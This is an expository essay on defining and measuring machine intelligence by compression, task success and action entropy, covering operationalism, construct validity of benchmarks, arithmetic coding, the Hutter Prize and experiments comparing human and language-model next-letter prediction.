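# Measuring machine intelligence by compression, task success and the entropy of future actions

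## What it means to define intelligence by a measurement

An operational definition fixes the meaning of a term by stating how to measure it. If intelligence is defined this way, a machine's intelligence is its score on the stated procedure, and anyone who disputes the score has to dispute the procedure. The Turing test, which a machine passes if judges cannot tell it from a person in typed conversation, was an early attempt. It returns only a pass or a fail, and the result depends on who the judges are. A graded scale needs a quantity to measure, or criterion, and the three natural candidates are compression, task success and the entropy of future actions.

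If intelligence is measured by compression, a system is more intelligent the fewer bits it needs to record data without losing any of it. Compressing a text requires finding patterns in it, and finding patterns is much of what people mean by understanding.

Another definition measures intelligence by task success, so a system is more intelligent the better it achieves goals or wins games compared with some reference player. The intuition is that intelligence shows in a system's results, however the system works inside.

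Under the last measure, discounted action entropy, a system is more intelligent the more variety it keeps in its present and future actions, with later steps counting for less. A chess player with one legal move left, or a firm that has spent all its cash, has few options and has usually made a mistake earlier.

### Concepts as sets of operations

The idea of defining a concept by how it is measured comes from physics. Percy Bridgman wrote in *The logic of modern physics* (1927) that "we mean by any concept nothing more than a set of operations". His laboratory work at Harvard gave him practical reasons to care about measurement. He reached pressures nearly a hundred times higher than anyone before him, and every known pressure gauge broke down on the way (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Operationalism*, 2009), so he had to devise new measures for each new range.

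Bridgman's main example was length. To measure a house, a person lays a rod end over end and counts. To find distances across a large piece of land, a surveyor measures one base line with a tape, sights distant points from both ends, and calculates the other distances from the angles. This procedure assumes that light travels in straight lines and that the geometry of light beams is Euclidean. No one can use a rod to measure the distance to a star. Bridgman held that each set of operations strictly defines a separate concept and should have its own name. In practice, one word is enough because the procedures give the same number, within experimental error, wherever more than one of them applies.

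If each way of measuring defines its own concept, then compression, task success and action entropy are three different concepts. Calling all of them "intelligence" would be justified only if their scores agreed when the same agents took all the tests, just as we use the word "length" for the results of different measuring methods because those results agree where the methods overlap.

Psychology had reached a similar position four years earlier. In 1923, the psychologist Edwin Boring wrote in *Intelligence as the Tests Test It* that "intelligence is what the tests test." Legg and Hutter (2007) remarked in *Universal Intelligence* that this is less facetious than it first appears. Boring started from the facts that people who take a test twice get about the same score, and that a second test separates them in roughly the same way. Children also improve until about fourteen, on average, and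 tend to keep their rank as they do. Something stable lies behind these facts, and he proposed to call it intelligence "until further scientific observation allows us to extend the definition".

Boring expected the extension to come from correlation, the degree to which two sets of scores rise and fall together (1 is perfect agreement, 0 is none). An intelligence test of the time was a battery of smaller tests of abilities such as arithmetic and verbal relations. Boring noted that whole batteries correlated more strongly with one another than the small tests within a battery did. He reasoned that each small test draws on a special ability and a common factor, and that the special abilities cancel out in the total. He acknowledged that this covered little. Some competent army surgeons had scored low, which he did not consider a paradox because the tests did not measure skill or knowledge.

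The journalist Walter Lippmann (1922), in *The Mystery Of The "A" Men*, complained that people take an intelligence test for something like a foot rule because its result is a number. He described how a tester invented puzzles, tried them on children, and kept for the twelve-year-olds a puzzle that sixty percent of twelve-year-olds and twenty percent of eleven-year-olds could do. A child asked to define pity passed by answering "to be sorry for some one" but failed by answering "mercy." Lippmann concluded that nobody knows whether such puzzles test intelligence.

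### How an exact measure can miss its object

*On the universal definition of intelligence* (Chen, 2026) gives the example of defining intelligence as the time a person takes to run 100 metres. Anyone with a stopwatch can apply this definition, and two observers will agree on the result, but running speed has nothing to do with intelligence.

A strict operationalist cannot state that complaint. If the concept is nothing more than the measuring procedure, then the procedure is automatically valid, a point that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy credits to the philosopher Donald Gillies. To object that sprinting is the wrong thing to measure, a critic needs a meaning of "intelligence" that goes beyond the stopwatch reading. The doctrine's author conceded in 1938 that his equation of meanings with operations was "obviously going too far when taken out of context". Later psychologists kept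 operational definitions, but as provisional tools for specifying which observations count as signs of the thing under study.

To decide how close a definition must stay to the everyday word, Chen borrows from the philosopher Rudolf Carnap, who wanted the replacement for a vague concept to be similar to the original, exact, fruitful for science and simple. The replacement can still differ from the original. The everyday word "fish" once included whales, and zoologists benefited from adopting a narrower concept that excluded them. Carnap asked whether a replacement is satisfactory, or more satisfactory than its rivals, because the original concept is too vague to make any replacement simply right or wrong.

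The sprint lacks what psychologists call construct validity, which is the degree to which a test measures the property it is named after. In the classic account, *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (1955), Cronbach and Meehl pointed out that a researcher can define an animal's hunger as the time since its last meal, but that this definition won't satisfy anyone interested in hunger as a bodily need, because it leaves out how much energy the animal has spent.

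They illustrate their method for checking validity with a made-up example. Suppose a test score correlates 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when they hear that they have failed an exam. Using the score to predict sweating requires no interpretation. Claiming that the test measures proneness to anxiety does, because it might measure academic ambition instead. If the score also correlates 0.45 with friends' ratings of how tense the student is, and hardly at all with career aims, then anxiety is the better interpretation. The case for it rests on the whole pattern, including the correlations that ought to be absent, rather than on any single correlation.

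People can also come to trust a measure more than the judgement that first supported it. They first judged temperature by feel. A column of mercury does not look like a measure of heat, but its height tracked what people felt, different observers agreed on the reading, and samples of one material melted at nearly the same reading each time. Kinetic theory then explained why mercury expands when heated. By that stage, Cronbach and Meehl observed, people trusted the thermometer more than their own sense of temperature. This is the best precedent for replacing intuitions about intelligence with a formula, and it shows how much supporting evidence such a replacement needs.

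Most tests of AI systems lack good evidence of construct validity, meaning evidence that they measure what they claim to measure. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks, which are standard sets of tasks with a scoring rule. About 78% defined what they were meant to measure, and nearly half of those definitions were contested. Only 53% of the articles offered any evidence of construct validity. The reviewers' bar for evidence was low, since they counted authors' suggestions that their design captured users' intentions better.

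Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, ran this check on 53 models and 56 benchmarks. One benchmark, BBQ, is meant to detect social bias. A typical item tells the model that Maria and John often go to the gym together and asks who is strong. The right answer is that there isn't enough information to tell. A prejudiced model may answer "John", but so may a model that reasons badly, and the ranking of models by BBQ accuracy resembled rankings on reasoning benchmarks more than rankings on other bias benchmarks. In a comparison of reasoning, comprehension and refusal benchmarks, a shared scoring format predicted agreement about twice as strongly as a shared subject did. Benchmarks for reasoning and for knowledge ranked the models so similarly that the two subjects were hard to tell apart. A general ability that raises every score, like Boring's common factor,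 would also produce that last result, and Desai and colleagues did not correct for one.

Some researchers would rather not define intelligence. Vastola (2025), in *What is intelligence?*, relays the AI researcher Jascha Sohl-Dickstein's argument that the Wright brothers went from flights of tens of feet to flights of tens of miles without defining flight, and that people can likewise see AI improve without defining intelligence. Vastola accepts this but still wants a working definition, to separate questions that research can answer from those it cannot. The analogy favours measurement. We can see the Wrights' progress because somebody recorded the distances in exact units. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *What is Intelligence?* makes the same observation about self-driving cars. Engineers logged accident rates and the share of a trip that a car drove unaided when nobody had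 precisely defined "self-driving car".

### Agents, bits and discounted sums

All three criteria describe what is being tested as an agent, meaning any system, human or machine, that receives observations and chooses actions. The environment is whatever the agent acts on. For a chess program, this is the board, the rules and the opponent. A policy is the rule by which the agent picks an action in each situation, and it may involve chance, as in "turn left three times out of four". *Tests of Machine Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) represents the exchange as a growing history of observations, rewards and actions, and the policy as a set of probabilities for the next action given that history.

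An outcome of probability p carries −log₂ p bits. Heads on a fair coin has probability 1/2 and carries 1 bit, an outcome of probability 1/8 carries 3 bits, and a certain outcome carries none. Suppose a predictor is given "the cat sat on the ma" and assigns the letter t a probability of 1/2. If t comes next, recording it takes 1 bit. A predictor that treats 32 characters as equally likely needs 5 bits for the same letter. The code length of a text is the sum of the bits for all its characters, so better prediction produces a shorter file.

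Entropy is the average number of bits that a random choice carries:

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

A fair coin flip has an entropy of 1 bit, and a choice among four equally likely options has 2 bits. A coin that lands heads nine times in ten has only 0.47 bits, because its result is mostly predictable. Compression and action entropy are both measured in bits, but a compressor scores better when it needs fewer bits for the data it receives, whereas an agent scores higher on action entropy when its choices have more bits.

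The Kolmogorov complexity of an object is the length of the shortest program that outputs it. A string that repeats "01" a million times is two million characters long, but one line of code prints it. A record of two million fair coin tosses almost certainly has no program much shorter than itself. Kolmogorov complexity captures "amount of pattern" exactly, but no general procedure can compute it. Finding a short program proves that the complexity is at most that program's length. There is no general way to prove that no shorter program exists, because some candidates keep running and no general method can tell which of them will eventually stop.

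The discount factor, written γ, is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much each later step counts relative to the one before. With γ = 0.9, a stream that pays 1 at every step for ever is worth

1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 1 / (1 − 0.9) = 10

and an agent that always chooses evenly among four actions has a discounted action entropy of 2 × 10 = 20 bits. With γ = 0.99 the stream of ones is worth 100.

### Five questions to ask of a criterion

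Legg and Hutter rated eleven tests of machine intelligence on a dozen properties, including validity, objectivity and practicality. A shorter list of questions is enough to identify most problems with such tests.

1. Can anyone compute it? A definition can be perfectly exact and yield no number, as Kolmogorov complexity does. A practical test must then use a computable stand-in, which by Bridgman's rule is a different concept.

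2. Can humans take the test? A comparison between a person and a machine needs one procedure that both can follow, or two procedures with good evidence that they agree. Borrowing human tests is no easy way out. An IQ score, as Legg and Hutter point out, only places a person relative to a larger group, and the corresponding group of machines would change with every advance in technology.

3. Does the score depend on arbitrary choices? Take one agent that earns 1 point a step for ten steps and then nothing, and another that earns nothing for ten steps and 1 point a step ever after. With γ = 0.9 the early earner wins by 6.5 to 3.5. With γ = 0.99 it loses by 9.6 to 90.4. The agents have not changed. Resources raise the same problem: MIRI suggests dividing an agent's success by what it used up to get there, which can reorder a ranking as well.

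4. Can the score go up without any gain in ability? Human IQ tests take for granted that the person sitting them is not a bundle of tricks for IQ questions. Legg and Hutter note that a computer may be exactly that, with one routine for number sequences and another for verbal analogies, and so earn a respectable score while being next to useless at anything else.

5. Does it predict anything else? Alfred Binet's scale, the ancestor of modern IQ tests, won acceptance because children's scores tended to agree with their teachers' opinions, and Cronbach and Meehl thought that without this agreement psychologists would have thrown it out, as they had thrown out reaction times. By 1955 the order of trust had reversed. If a child scored 135 and three teachers called him stupid, a psychologist would look for what was distorting the teachers' judgement.

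## Scoring a machine by how well it compresses data

A symbol with probability p adds −log₂ p bits to a text's code length, which is usually not a whole number. A letter with a probability of 0.99 should add 0.0145 bits, but no file can hold a fraction of a bit. If a compressor replaced each letter with its own string of ones and zeros, every letter would take up at least one bit, and an excellent predictor would compress text little better than a fair one. Arithmetic coding, which dates from the 1970s, avoids this problem by encoding the whole text as a single number.

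### From predictions to a file

Suppose a predictor for a three-letter alphabet always gives *a* a probability of 1/2, and *b* and *c* 1/4 each. To encode "bac", the coder starts with the interval from 0 to 1 and divides it in proportion to these probabilities, so that *a* gets 0 to 0.5, *b* gets 0.5 to 0.75 and *c* gets the rest. The first letter is *b*, so the coder keeps 0.5 to 0.75 and divides that in the same proportions. The letter *a* narrows the interval to 0.5 to 0.625, and *c* narrows it to 0.59375 to 0.625. The width is now 1/32, the product of the three probabilities, and the five binary digits 10011 are enough to identify the interval, since the binary fraction 0.10011 equals 0.59375. The individual letters contribute 2, 1 and 2 bits, which also add up to five.

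To recover the text, a decoder runs the same predictor and divides the interval in the same way. The number lies in the share for *b*, so the text starts with *b*. Within that share, the number lies in the part for *a*, so the second letter is *a*, and so on. A real predictor changes its probabilities after every letter, but the decoder can compute the same probabilities because at each step it has already recovered the letters the next prediction depends on.

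Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues (2023) report in *Language Modeling Is Compression* that the arithmetic code for an entire text is less than two bits longer than the ideal sum, plus a negligible amount for rounding. A tester can therefore calculate the compressed size by adding up −log₂ p, without producing a compressed file. Developers train language models to minimise the average of −log₂ p, which is the cross-entropy loss. Greene (2026) concludes in *Compression and Intelligence* that pretraining explicitly optimises a model's ability to encode data in few bits, and the loss figures that laboratories publish are average code lengths.

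Any compressor is also a predictor. If adding the letter *t* to a text makes the compressed file three bits longer, the compressor has in effect given *t* a probability of 1/8. Delétang and colleagues used this rule to generate new data with gzip, a common compression program that works mainly by replacing repeated strings with references to earlier copies.

### Solomonoff's ideal predictor

In 1964, Ray Solomonoff described an ideal predictor, and much of the case for treating compression as a measure of intelligence rests on it. Take every predictor that anyone could write as a program in some fixed programming language, and add up their predictions, giving a predictor whose program is ℓ bits long a weight of 2^(−ℓ). A 10-bit program gets a weight of about one in a thousand, and a 20-bit program about one in a million. If q(x) is the probability that predictor q gives to the data x, the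 mixture gives it

S(x) = Σ 2^(−ℓ(q)) q(x)

A sum of positive terms is at least as large as any one of them. Taking logarithms then gives, for every predictor q,

−log₂ S(x) ≤ −log₂ q(x) + ℓ(q)

The left side is the number of bits the ideal predictor needs to encode the data. It exceeds the number another predictor needs by at most the length of that predictor's program. If the best other predictor is a 1 MB program, the ideal predictor's encoding is at most 1 MB longer, whether the text is a gigabyte or a terabyte.

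This guarantee covers every pattern that a program could exploit, whatever the subject. Marcus Hutter, who funds the Hutter Prize for compression, gives the example in the prize's *Human Knowledge Compression Contest* of a sequence of 1,000 digits that begins 14159 and ends 01989. Someone who recognises the decimals of π can shorten the sequence and predict what follows it, because a short program prints them all, while someone who takes the digits for random can do neither. Hutter adds that an agent has to predict its environment well to act well in it, and so he treats compression as a measure of intelligence.

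The last step is weaker than the mathematics before it. Predicting the results of actions helps an agent choose among them, but the agent also needs goals and a way to search for actions that achieve them. Hutter names compression and utility maximisation as two key concepts for a formal definition of intelligence, and a compression test covers only the first.

No program can compute S(x), so a test can't measure systems against the ideal and can only compare computable systems with one another. Switching programming languages also changes the length of the shortest program for any data by at most a fixed amount, roughly the size of a translator between the two languages. This difference is negligible for a gigabyte of text but can dominate the result for a hundred bytes.

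### Turning a model's loss into a score

A tester first chooses data that was not in the system's training set, because a model that has memorised a text gives each next token a probability close to 1 and needs almost no bits to encode the text. Text published after training ended is safer than a random slice of the data held out before training. As Hutter notes, most images on the internet appear more than once, so a random split puts copies in both the training and test sets.

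The tester then runs the model over the text, records the probability it gave to each token that actually came next, and adds up the bits needed to encode those tokens. Scoring people takes a different procedure, because they do not state a probability for every letter. Many models can take in only a limited stretch of text, so the tester has to cut the data into pieces. Predictions are poor at the start of each piece, where the model has no earlier text to use. Delétang and colleagues found that gzip shrank a Wikipedia file to 32.3% of its size when it compressed the file whole, but only to 48.1% when they cut the file into pieces of 2,048 bytes. Two scores are comparable only if the pieces were the same length.

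The result must then be converted to bits per byte, because models divide text into tokens differently. For example, a model might have a loss of 1.2 nats per token, where a nat is the unit of information based on natural logarithms. That is about 1.73 bits per token, so if its tokens average 4 bytes, the model scores about 0.43 bits per byte.

1.2 / ln 2 = 1.2 / 0.693 = 1.73 bits per token

1.73 / 4 = 0.433 bits per byte

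A byte of raw text is 8 bits, so the compressed text is 0.433 / 8, or 5.4%, of the original size. A 1 GB file shrinks to 54 MB. A second model, with a loss of 1.0 nats per token and tokens that average 3 bytes, has a lower loss but compresses worse, because it needs 0.48 bits per byte.

The tester must also decide whether to count the size of the compressor. If the model in this example takes up 2 GB, the total for the 1 GB file is 2.05 GB, more than twice the size of the original. For a 1 TB file, the total is about 56 GB, of which the model is only 2 GB. The table adds a hypothetical 100 MB model with a loss of 1.6 nats per token, also at 4 bytes per token, and gzip at its rate for Wikipedia text.

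| Compressor | Total for 1 GB | Total for 1 TB |
|---|---|---|
| 2 GB model, size not counted | 54 MB | 54 GB |
| 2 GB model, size counted | 2.05 GB | 56 GB |
| 100 MB model, size counted | 172 MB | 72 GB |
| gzip | 323 MB | 323 GB |

When model size is counted, the small model scores better only on files smaller than about 105 GB. The ranking therefore depends on how much text the tester happens to use.

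A program that stores the whole test file can reproduce it with no further bits, though it has learned nothing. Counting the program's size removes this advantage. But a 2 GB model contains knowledge that would help with any text, so counting its full size against its score on one gigabyte of text understates what it can do. The size has to count when the test file is fixed and public, but it can be left out when the text was written after the model was finished, because the model cannot have stored it.

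A contest can also limit size instead of adding it to the score. OpenAI's *What Parameter Golf taught us* describes a 2026 contest in which the weights and training code together had to fit into 16 MB, and training was limited to ten minutes on eight H100 chips. Because every entry had the same size limit, the one with the lowest loss won, measured in bits per byte on unseen web text. Paudel and Sheshappanavar (2026), in *Parameter Golf*, count 2,037 submissions.

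### Learning while compressing

Finally, the tester decides whether the system may learn from the data while compressing it. A system that does so predicts a stretch of text, encodes it using more bits where its predictions were worse, and only then adjusts its weights using that stretch. The decoder can repeat every adjustment because it has recovered the same text by the same point. It ends up with identical weights, so the file doesn't need to store them.

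Tommy He (2026), in *tufazip*, used this method to compress data with a fairly large network even though the network's stored weights count toward the compressed size. The network has 163 million parameters, or 326 MB at two bytes each. The compressed package includes only 4.33 MB of pretrained starting weights, and the network learns the rest as it processes the file. The program reduced one billion bytes of Wikipedia to 105,388,353 bytes, including the decoder and the starting weights. Decompression is slow because the decoder has to redo all the learning. Downing (2026), in *One gigabyte of Wikipedia losslessly compressed to 105.39MB with self-learning AI transformer*, reports that compressing and decompressing the file each take about a week on two Nvidia B200 chips.

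Learning during the test changes what the score measures. A system that starts untrained predicts badly at first, and those early errors count towards the total, so its score reflects how fast it learns as well as how well it predicts by the end. Memorising past text improves the score only if it helps predict later text. The score of a trained model with frozen weights mostly reflects what it learned before the test. If intelligence means the ability to learn, it is better to test an untrained system, whereas a frozen model is the right one to test if intelligence means present ability.

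### The Hutter Prize

The Hutter Prize, the best-known contest of this kind, began in 2006 with a 100 MB file and moved to a larger one in 2020. Entrants must now exactly reproduce enwik9, the first billion bytes of an English Wikipedia snapshot from March 2006. The organisers explain in *500'000€ Prize for Compressing Human Knowledge* that they chose this task because file sizes are "hard numbers", while intelligence is "a slippery concept".

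The Hutter Prize rules add the size of the compression program to the size of the self-extracting archive. Programs may not use a graphics processor, more than 10 GB of memory or any outside data, and they must finish within about 49 hours on one of the organisers' test laptops. An entry that lowers the record from L bytes to S bytes earns €500,000 × (L − S)/L if the improvement is at least 1%.

Vladimir Ivanov set the current record of 100,424,672 bytes on July 24, 2026, and won €37,300. That is about a tenth of the original size, or 0.80 bits per byte. In Mahoney's *Large Text Compression Benchmark*, which uses the same file and also counts the size of the program, gzip's total is 322.6 MB. That benchmark offers no prize and has looser hardware limits. The prize's 2019 baseline was 116.7 MB, so the total has fallen by 14% in seven years, and about half of that reduction came from Ivanov's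 entry.

Because size is counted, stored weights are worth including only if they save more bytes elsewhere than they take up. *cmix-obias*, which held the record for five days before Ivanov's entry, includes 23,002 bytes of weights trained in advance.

The rules allow an entry to fail on every file except enwik9. This doesn't worry Hutter, because he expects the big gains to come from programs that learn the rules of language from the text, and such programs will do well on other text too. Counting the program's size also discourages entrants from writing thousands of rules by hand for one file, since those rules would take up space. The size of the file is a more serious limitation. A program with more than 100 MB of weights cannot win, which excludes nearly every large language model, however capable. The record therefore shows how well a small program can learn from a gigabyte of text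 on an ordinary computer.

### Language models on text, images and sound

In 2023, Delétang and colleagues instead tested large models with frozen weights. They prepared a gigabyte each of Wikipedia text, greyscale image patches and recorded English speech, cut the data into 2,048-byte pieces, and computed code lengths from the models' predictions.

Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model trained mainly on text, compressed the images to 43.4% of their original size and the speech to 16.4%. PNG, a format designed for images, compressed them only to 58.5%, and FLAC, designed for audio, compressed the speech only to 30.3%. Chinchilla was picking up regularities in the pixels and sound waves from the 2 kilobytes of data in its context.

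A tester should try several kinds of data, because a model that compresses one kind well may enlarge another. A much smaller network of 3.2 million parameters, trained only on Wikipedia, reduced the text to 17.0% of its original size, about half of what gzip needed, but more than doubled the size of the images and the speech. No lossless compressor can shorten every file, because there are fewer short files than long ones, so the researchers also included random data as a check. Llama 2, with 7 billion parameters, made the random data 3.2% larger.

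Llama 2 compressed the Wikipedia file to 8.9% of its original size, which is smaller than today's Hutter Prize record. But with the model's 14 GB of weights included, the total was 14 times the size of the original file. The text result also doesn't meet the requirement that the data be unseen, since the file dates from 2006 and large text models almost certainly train on much of Wikipedia. The image and speech results, now three years old, are better evidence of general pattern-finding.

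### Asking a model to write the program

A file compressed by arithmetic coding with a language model cannot be decoded without that model, whereas Kolmogorov complexity is the length of the shortest program that produces the data on its own. Yoran, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *The KoLMogorov Test*, measured compression in this second sense more directly by giving a model a sequence of bytes and asking for the shortest program that prints it.

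One example is a sequence of 74 numbers, or 592 bits. It contains a stretch that counts up in threes from 110 to 173, another that counts up in fives, and a few numbers that follow no pattern. Since gzip looks for repeated strings, it cannot shorten the sequence. A program that describes each stretch and joins them takes 320 bits.

For the test on real data, the researchers used pieces of audio, Wikipedia text and human DNA, mostly 128 bytes long. They ran each program that a model wrote. If the output was correct, they compressed the program with gzip and measured its length. If the output contained any error, they counted the size of the original sequence instead. The model's size does not need to be counted, because the program runs without the model.

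On real data, GPT-4o wrote a program with the wrong output 40% of the time, and Llama 3.1 with 405 billion parameters did so 78% of the time. A program that stored the numbers in a list and printed them would always have been correct, but it would not have compressed the data. Some of the faulty programs were too simple to produce the sequence, and others repeated it in needlessly complicated ways. These models date from 2024, so their failure rates are not a reliable guide to those of current models.

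The researchers also built a small programming language, generated a million random programs in it, and trained models on pairs of programs and outputs. One of these models, with 1.5 billion parameters, beat the larger general models on new sequences generated the same way, but did poorly on real audio, text and DNA.

Nobody knows the shortest program for a piece of real data, so a poor score may mean that the model missed a pattern or that there was none to find. At this length, the score also depends a good deal on how programs are measured. Yoran and colleagues found that an encoding designed for their own small language gave shorter totals than gzip did for the same kind of program. This difference is the fixed overhead of choosing a language, which would be negligible for a gigabyte file.

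### Does lossless coding measure the wrong detail?

A lossless compressor has to reproduce every typing error and every speck in a photograph. People remember the gist and forget the rest, so it seems odd to judge intelligence by lossless compression, where most of the bits may encode details that nobody cares about.

Hutter gives several replies on the Hutter Prize site. The Wikipedia file is clean, with few errors. The noise it does contain adds about the same amount to every contestant's compressed size, so it does not change who wins. It is also hard to say in advance what is noise. For example, some keyboards swap *y* and *z*, so a typing error can reveal the writer's country, which may be related to the article's subject. Adding a list of corrections can also turn any lossy compressor into a lossless one.

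These replies work fairly well for ranking systems on clean text, but less well for measuring how far apart the systems are. If 40 MB of each compressed file is pure noise, totals of 50 MB and 60 MB look close, although one system used 10 MB for the patterns and the other used 20 MB. The problem is worse for images and sound, which contain far more noise than edited text.

A forecaster can be much more accurate and still barely shrink a compressed file. Sina's *AI预测电价准确率提升了50%，为什么压缩文件却几乎没变小？* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes an independent researcher who compressed data with TimesFM-3, a Google forecasting model. Its forecasts of the load on American power grids were 51% more accurate than those of a standard linear method, yet the compressed file hardly got smaller. Much of the reason is that halving a forecaster's typical error leaves about half as many plausible values for each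 reading, which saves only one bit. If a reading previously took 12 bits, the file shrinks by 8%.

A deeper version of the objection does not depend on noise. A detective novel of 500,000 bytes takes about 216,000 bits to encode at the 0.433 bits per byte of the worked example. If the last chapter names one of twelve suspects as the murderer, and the predictor assigns them equal probability, the name takes log₂ 12, or about 3.6 bits. Solving the murder from the clues saves at most 3.6 bits, less than 0.002% of the total. A slightly better model of where the author puts commas would save more. Hutter's replies do not address this, because the murderer's name and the commas are both real patterns. They differ in importance, but code length gives every bit the same weight.

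A tester can respond by scoring only the parts that require understanding. For example, they could count the bits the compressor needs to encode the murderer's name given the rest of the book. The score is still an exact code length, but it now depends on someone's judgement about which parts count as well as on the compressor.

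## Getting a compression score for humans

A language model gives a probability for every possible next token, so a tester can score it by adding up −log₂ p for the tokens that actually appear. People can't report their expectations this precisely. Anyone who reads "the cat sat on the ma" expects a *t*, but few could say whether its probability is 0.9 or 0.99, and the letter adds about ten times as many bits to the score at 0.9 as at 0.99.

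Researchers who study reading usually estimate such probabilities with a cloze task. They show many people the start of a sentence, ask for the next word, and estimate each word's probability as the share of people who gave it. *An Existence Proof for Neural Language Models That Can Explain Garden-Path Effects* (2026) points out that this method can't reliably estimate low probabilities. If none of forty people gives the word that comes next, its estimated probability is zero and its code length is infinite, so a compression score for humans needs another method.

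### Counting guesses

In *Prediction and Entropy of Printed English*, Claude Shannon (1951) describes a game in which a person sees the text so far and guesses the next symbol until they get it right, then moves on. The text has only 27 symbols, the letters and the space. In one passage of 102 symbols, the guesser got 79 right on the first guess, needed two guesses for 8, and needed more than five for another 8.

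These counts contain the whole text, because an exact copy of the guesser would make the same guesses in the same order. If the counts begin 1, 1, 5, the copy writes down their first guess for each of the first two letters and their fifth guess for the third. Since most of the counts are 1, they take few bits to encode. The entropy of the counts is therefore a code length this guesser achieves.

If qᵢ is the share of letters that take i guesses, Shannon's bounds on the entropy H of the text, in bits per letter, are

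Σ i(qᵢ − qᵢ₊₁) log₂ i ≤ H ≤ −Σ qᵢ log₂ qᵢ

Suppose someone gets 80% of letters on the first guess, 10% on the second and 10% on the third. The bounds are then 0.48 and 0.92 bits. The same counts could come from a guesser who gives their three guesses probabilities of 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1 for every letter, which corresponds to the upper bound, or from one who is certain of 70% of the letters and considers three options equally likely for each of the rest, which corresponds to the lower bound.

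Shannon proved the lower bound only for an ideal guesser, though he believed from rough calculations that it held for his data. Liu (2024) gives a counterexample in *Predicting AGI by the Turing Test*. A text that strictly alternates between two letters has zero entropy, but someone who deliberately guesses wrong first always needs two guesses, so the formula gives a lower bound of 2 bits. The upper bound holds for any guesser, so it is the one to use for scoring a person.

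For his main experiment, Shannon took a hundred samples from Dumas Malone's biography *Jefferson the Virginian*. His only subject was his wife, according to *Entropy Rate Estimation for English via a Large Cognitive Experiment* (Ren, Takahashi and Tanaka-Ishii, 2019). The subject could consult a dictionary and tables of letter frequencies. With about 100 letters of context, 80% of first guesses at the next letter were right, and the results gave bounds of 0.6 and 1.3 bits per letter on the entropy of English.

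### Letting people bet

Guess counts don't record how confident a person was. In 1978, Thomas Cover and Roger King measured this confidence by having people bet on each letter. The player divides all their money among the 27 symbols, gets back 27 times the stake on the correct symbol, and loses the other stakes.

A player who puts half their money on the correct letter ends up with 13.5 times as much. One who spreads it evenly neither gains nor loses. If Sₙ is the factor by which the player's money has grown after n letters, their code length in bits per letter is

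log₂ 27 − (1/n) log₂ Sₙ

For the player who always stakes half on the correct letter, this is 4.75 − 3.75 = 1 bit, the same as −log₂ ½. Players' money grows fastest in the long run if they stake on each letter a share of their money equal to the probability they give it. A player who bets everything on one letter loses it all at the first mistake.

Ren and colleagues report that twelve people bet on 75 characters from the Jefferson biography and scored between 1.29 and 1.90 bits per letter. Two others bet on 220 characters from a popular psychology book and scored 1.26 and 1.30. Teahan and Cleary (1996) note in *The Entropy of English Using PPM-Based Models* that a weighted combination of the twelve players' bets gave 1.25 bits.

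A 75-character sample is shorter than one long sentence, and sentences vary a lot in how predictable they are. *The Complexity and Entropy of Literary Styles* (Kontoyiannis, 1997) used a computer algorithm to estimate the entropy of five Jane Austen extracts of that length, and got values from 1.25 to 1.84 bits. The choice of sentence could therefore affect the score about as much as the choice of player.

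### A replication with 683 people

Ren and colleagues tried to repeat the betting experiment online, but most participants gave up before the end, so the researchers went back to Shannon's game. They recruited 683 people in the United States, Canada, Britain and Australia, and collected 172,954 letter predictions on 225 sentences from the *Wall Street Journal*. The share of correct first guesses rose from under 20% for the opening letter to nearly 80% after 100 letters.

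Extrapolated to unlimited context, the upper bound was about 1.41 bits per letter for all participants and 1.22 for the 1,000 best sessions. The researchers chose 1.22 as their result because they wanted to estimate the entropy of English, and the best predictors come closest to it. The 1.41 figure better describes a typical participant. Selecting the best sessions also favours people who happened to get easy sentences.

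The replication also casts doubt on the precision of Shannon's figure. When Ren and colleagues drew random sets of 100 sessions from their data, 90% of the estimates fell between 1.12 and 1.47 bits. The average was too low, because a small sample tends to miss the rare, surprising letters that take the most bits to encode.

By 2019 a neural network had reached 1.08 bits per letter on Wikipedia text reduced to the same 27 symbols. That is lower than any of these human scores, but the human scores came from different texts. Kontoyiannis's algorithm gave 0.92 bits for the King James Bible and 2.15 for James Joyce, so a fair comparison needs people and machines to predict the same text.

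### People against language models

*Language Models Are Better Than Humans at Next-token Prediction* (Shlegeris, Roger and colleagues, 2022) tested people and language models on the same collection of web pages. In one task, 60 people guessed the next token, saw the correct answer, and went on to the next. They made 18,530 guesses and were right 29% of the time on average. GPT-3 was right 56% of the time, and a model with only 125 million parameters beat every participant.

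The researchers designed another task to estimate human perplexity, which is 2 raised to the number of bits per token, because accuracy on the top guess isn't a code length. They showed 54 people a passage and two possible next tokens, one real and one generated by GPT-2 small. Participants rated how likely one token was relative to the other by choosing one of eleven percentages from 1% to 99%.

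Such comparisons are enough to recover a probability. Suppose the real token is *mat*, and a person thinks *sofa* half as likely, *roof* a quarter as likely, and everything else impossible. The probability of *mat* is then

1 / (1 + 0.5 + 0.25) = 0.57

A full calculation would need a comparison with each of about 50,000 tokens. The researchers asked only about a few tokens sampled from GPT-2 small, and weighted the answers to correct for that selection. They also pooled answers from different people, which assumes that everyone assigns the same probabilities.

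Humans scored a higher perplexity than GPT-2 small, a model with 117 million parameters. Shlegeris and colleagues tested other models with the same procedure, rounding their answers to the same eleven options. With so few samples, the method tends to make any predictor look better than it is, which helped the humans. But it also penalises people who are bad at stating odds, and some players found the scoring confusing.

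### Is the comparison fair?

People don't read in tokens, which can be fragments of words. When Shlegeris and colleagues kept only tokens that were whole words, the accuracy gap narrowed considerably, perhaps partly because this removed many rare names. The perplexity result did not change.

The players also had little practice compared with a model, whose training consists entirely of this task. Seven of them made more than 500 guesses, which took about five hours, and still scored only 26% to 32%. The researchers think that some people might beat medium-sized models with enough practice, but that even the best are very unlikely to beat much larger ones.

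Nobody measured how much tiredness lowered the scores, but Ren's data give some idea of how much attention and skill could matter. The best sessions beat the overall figure by 0.19 bits per letter, or roughly 0.85 bits per token at 4.5 characters per token. In Shlegeris's tests on another text collection, a model with 6 billion parameters beat one with 125 million by about 1.2 bits per token. A careful human might therefore make up much of the difference between a small model and one nearly fifty times its size, so a small model's narrow win is weak evidence that it predicts text better than humans can.

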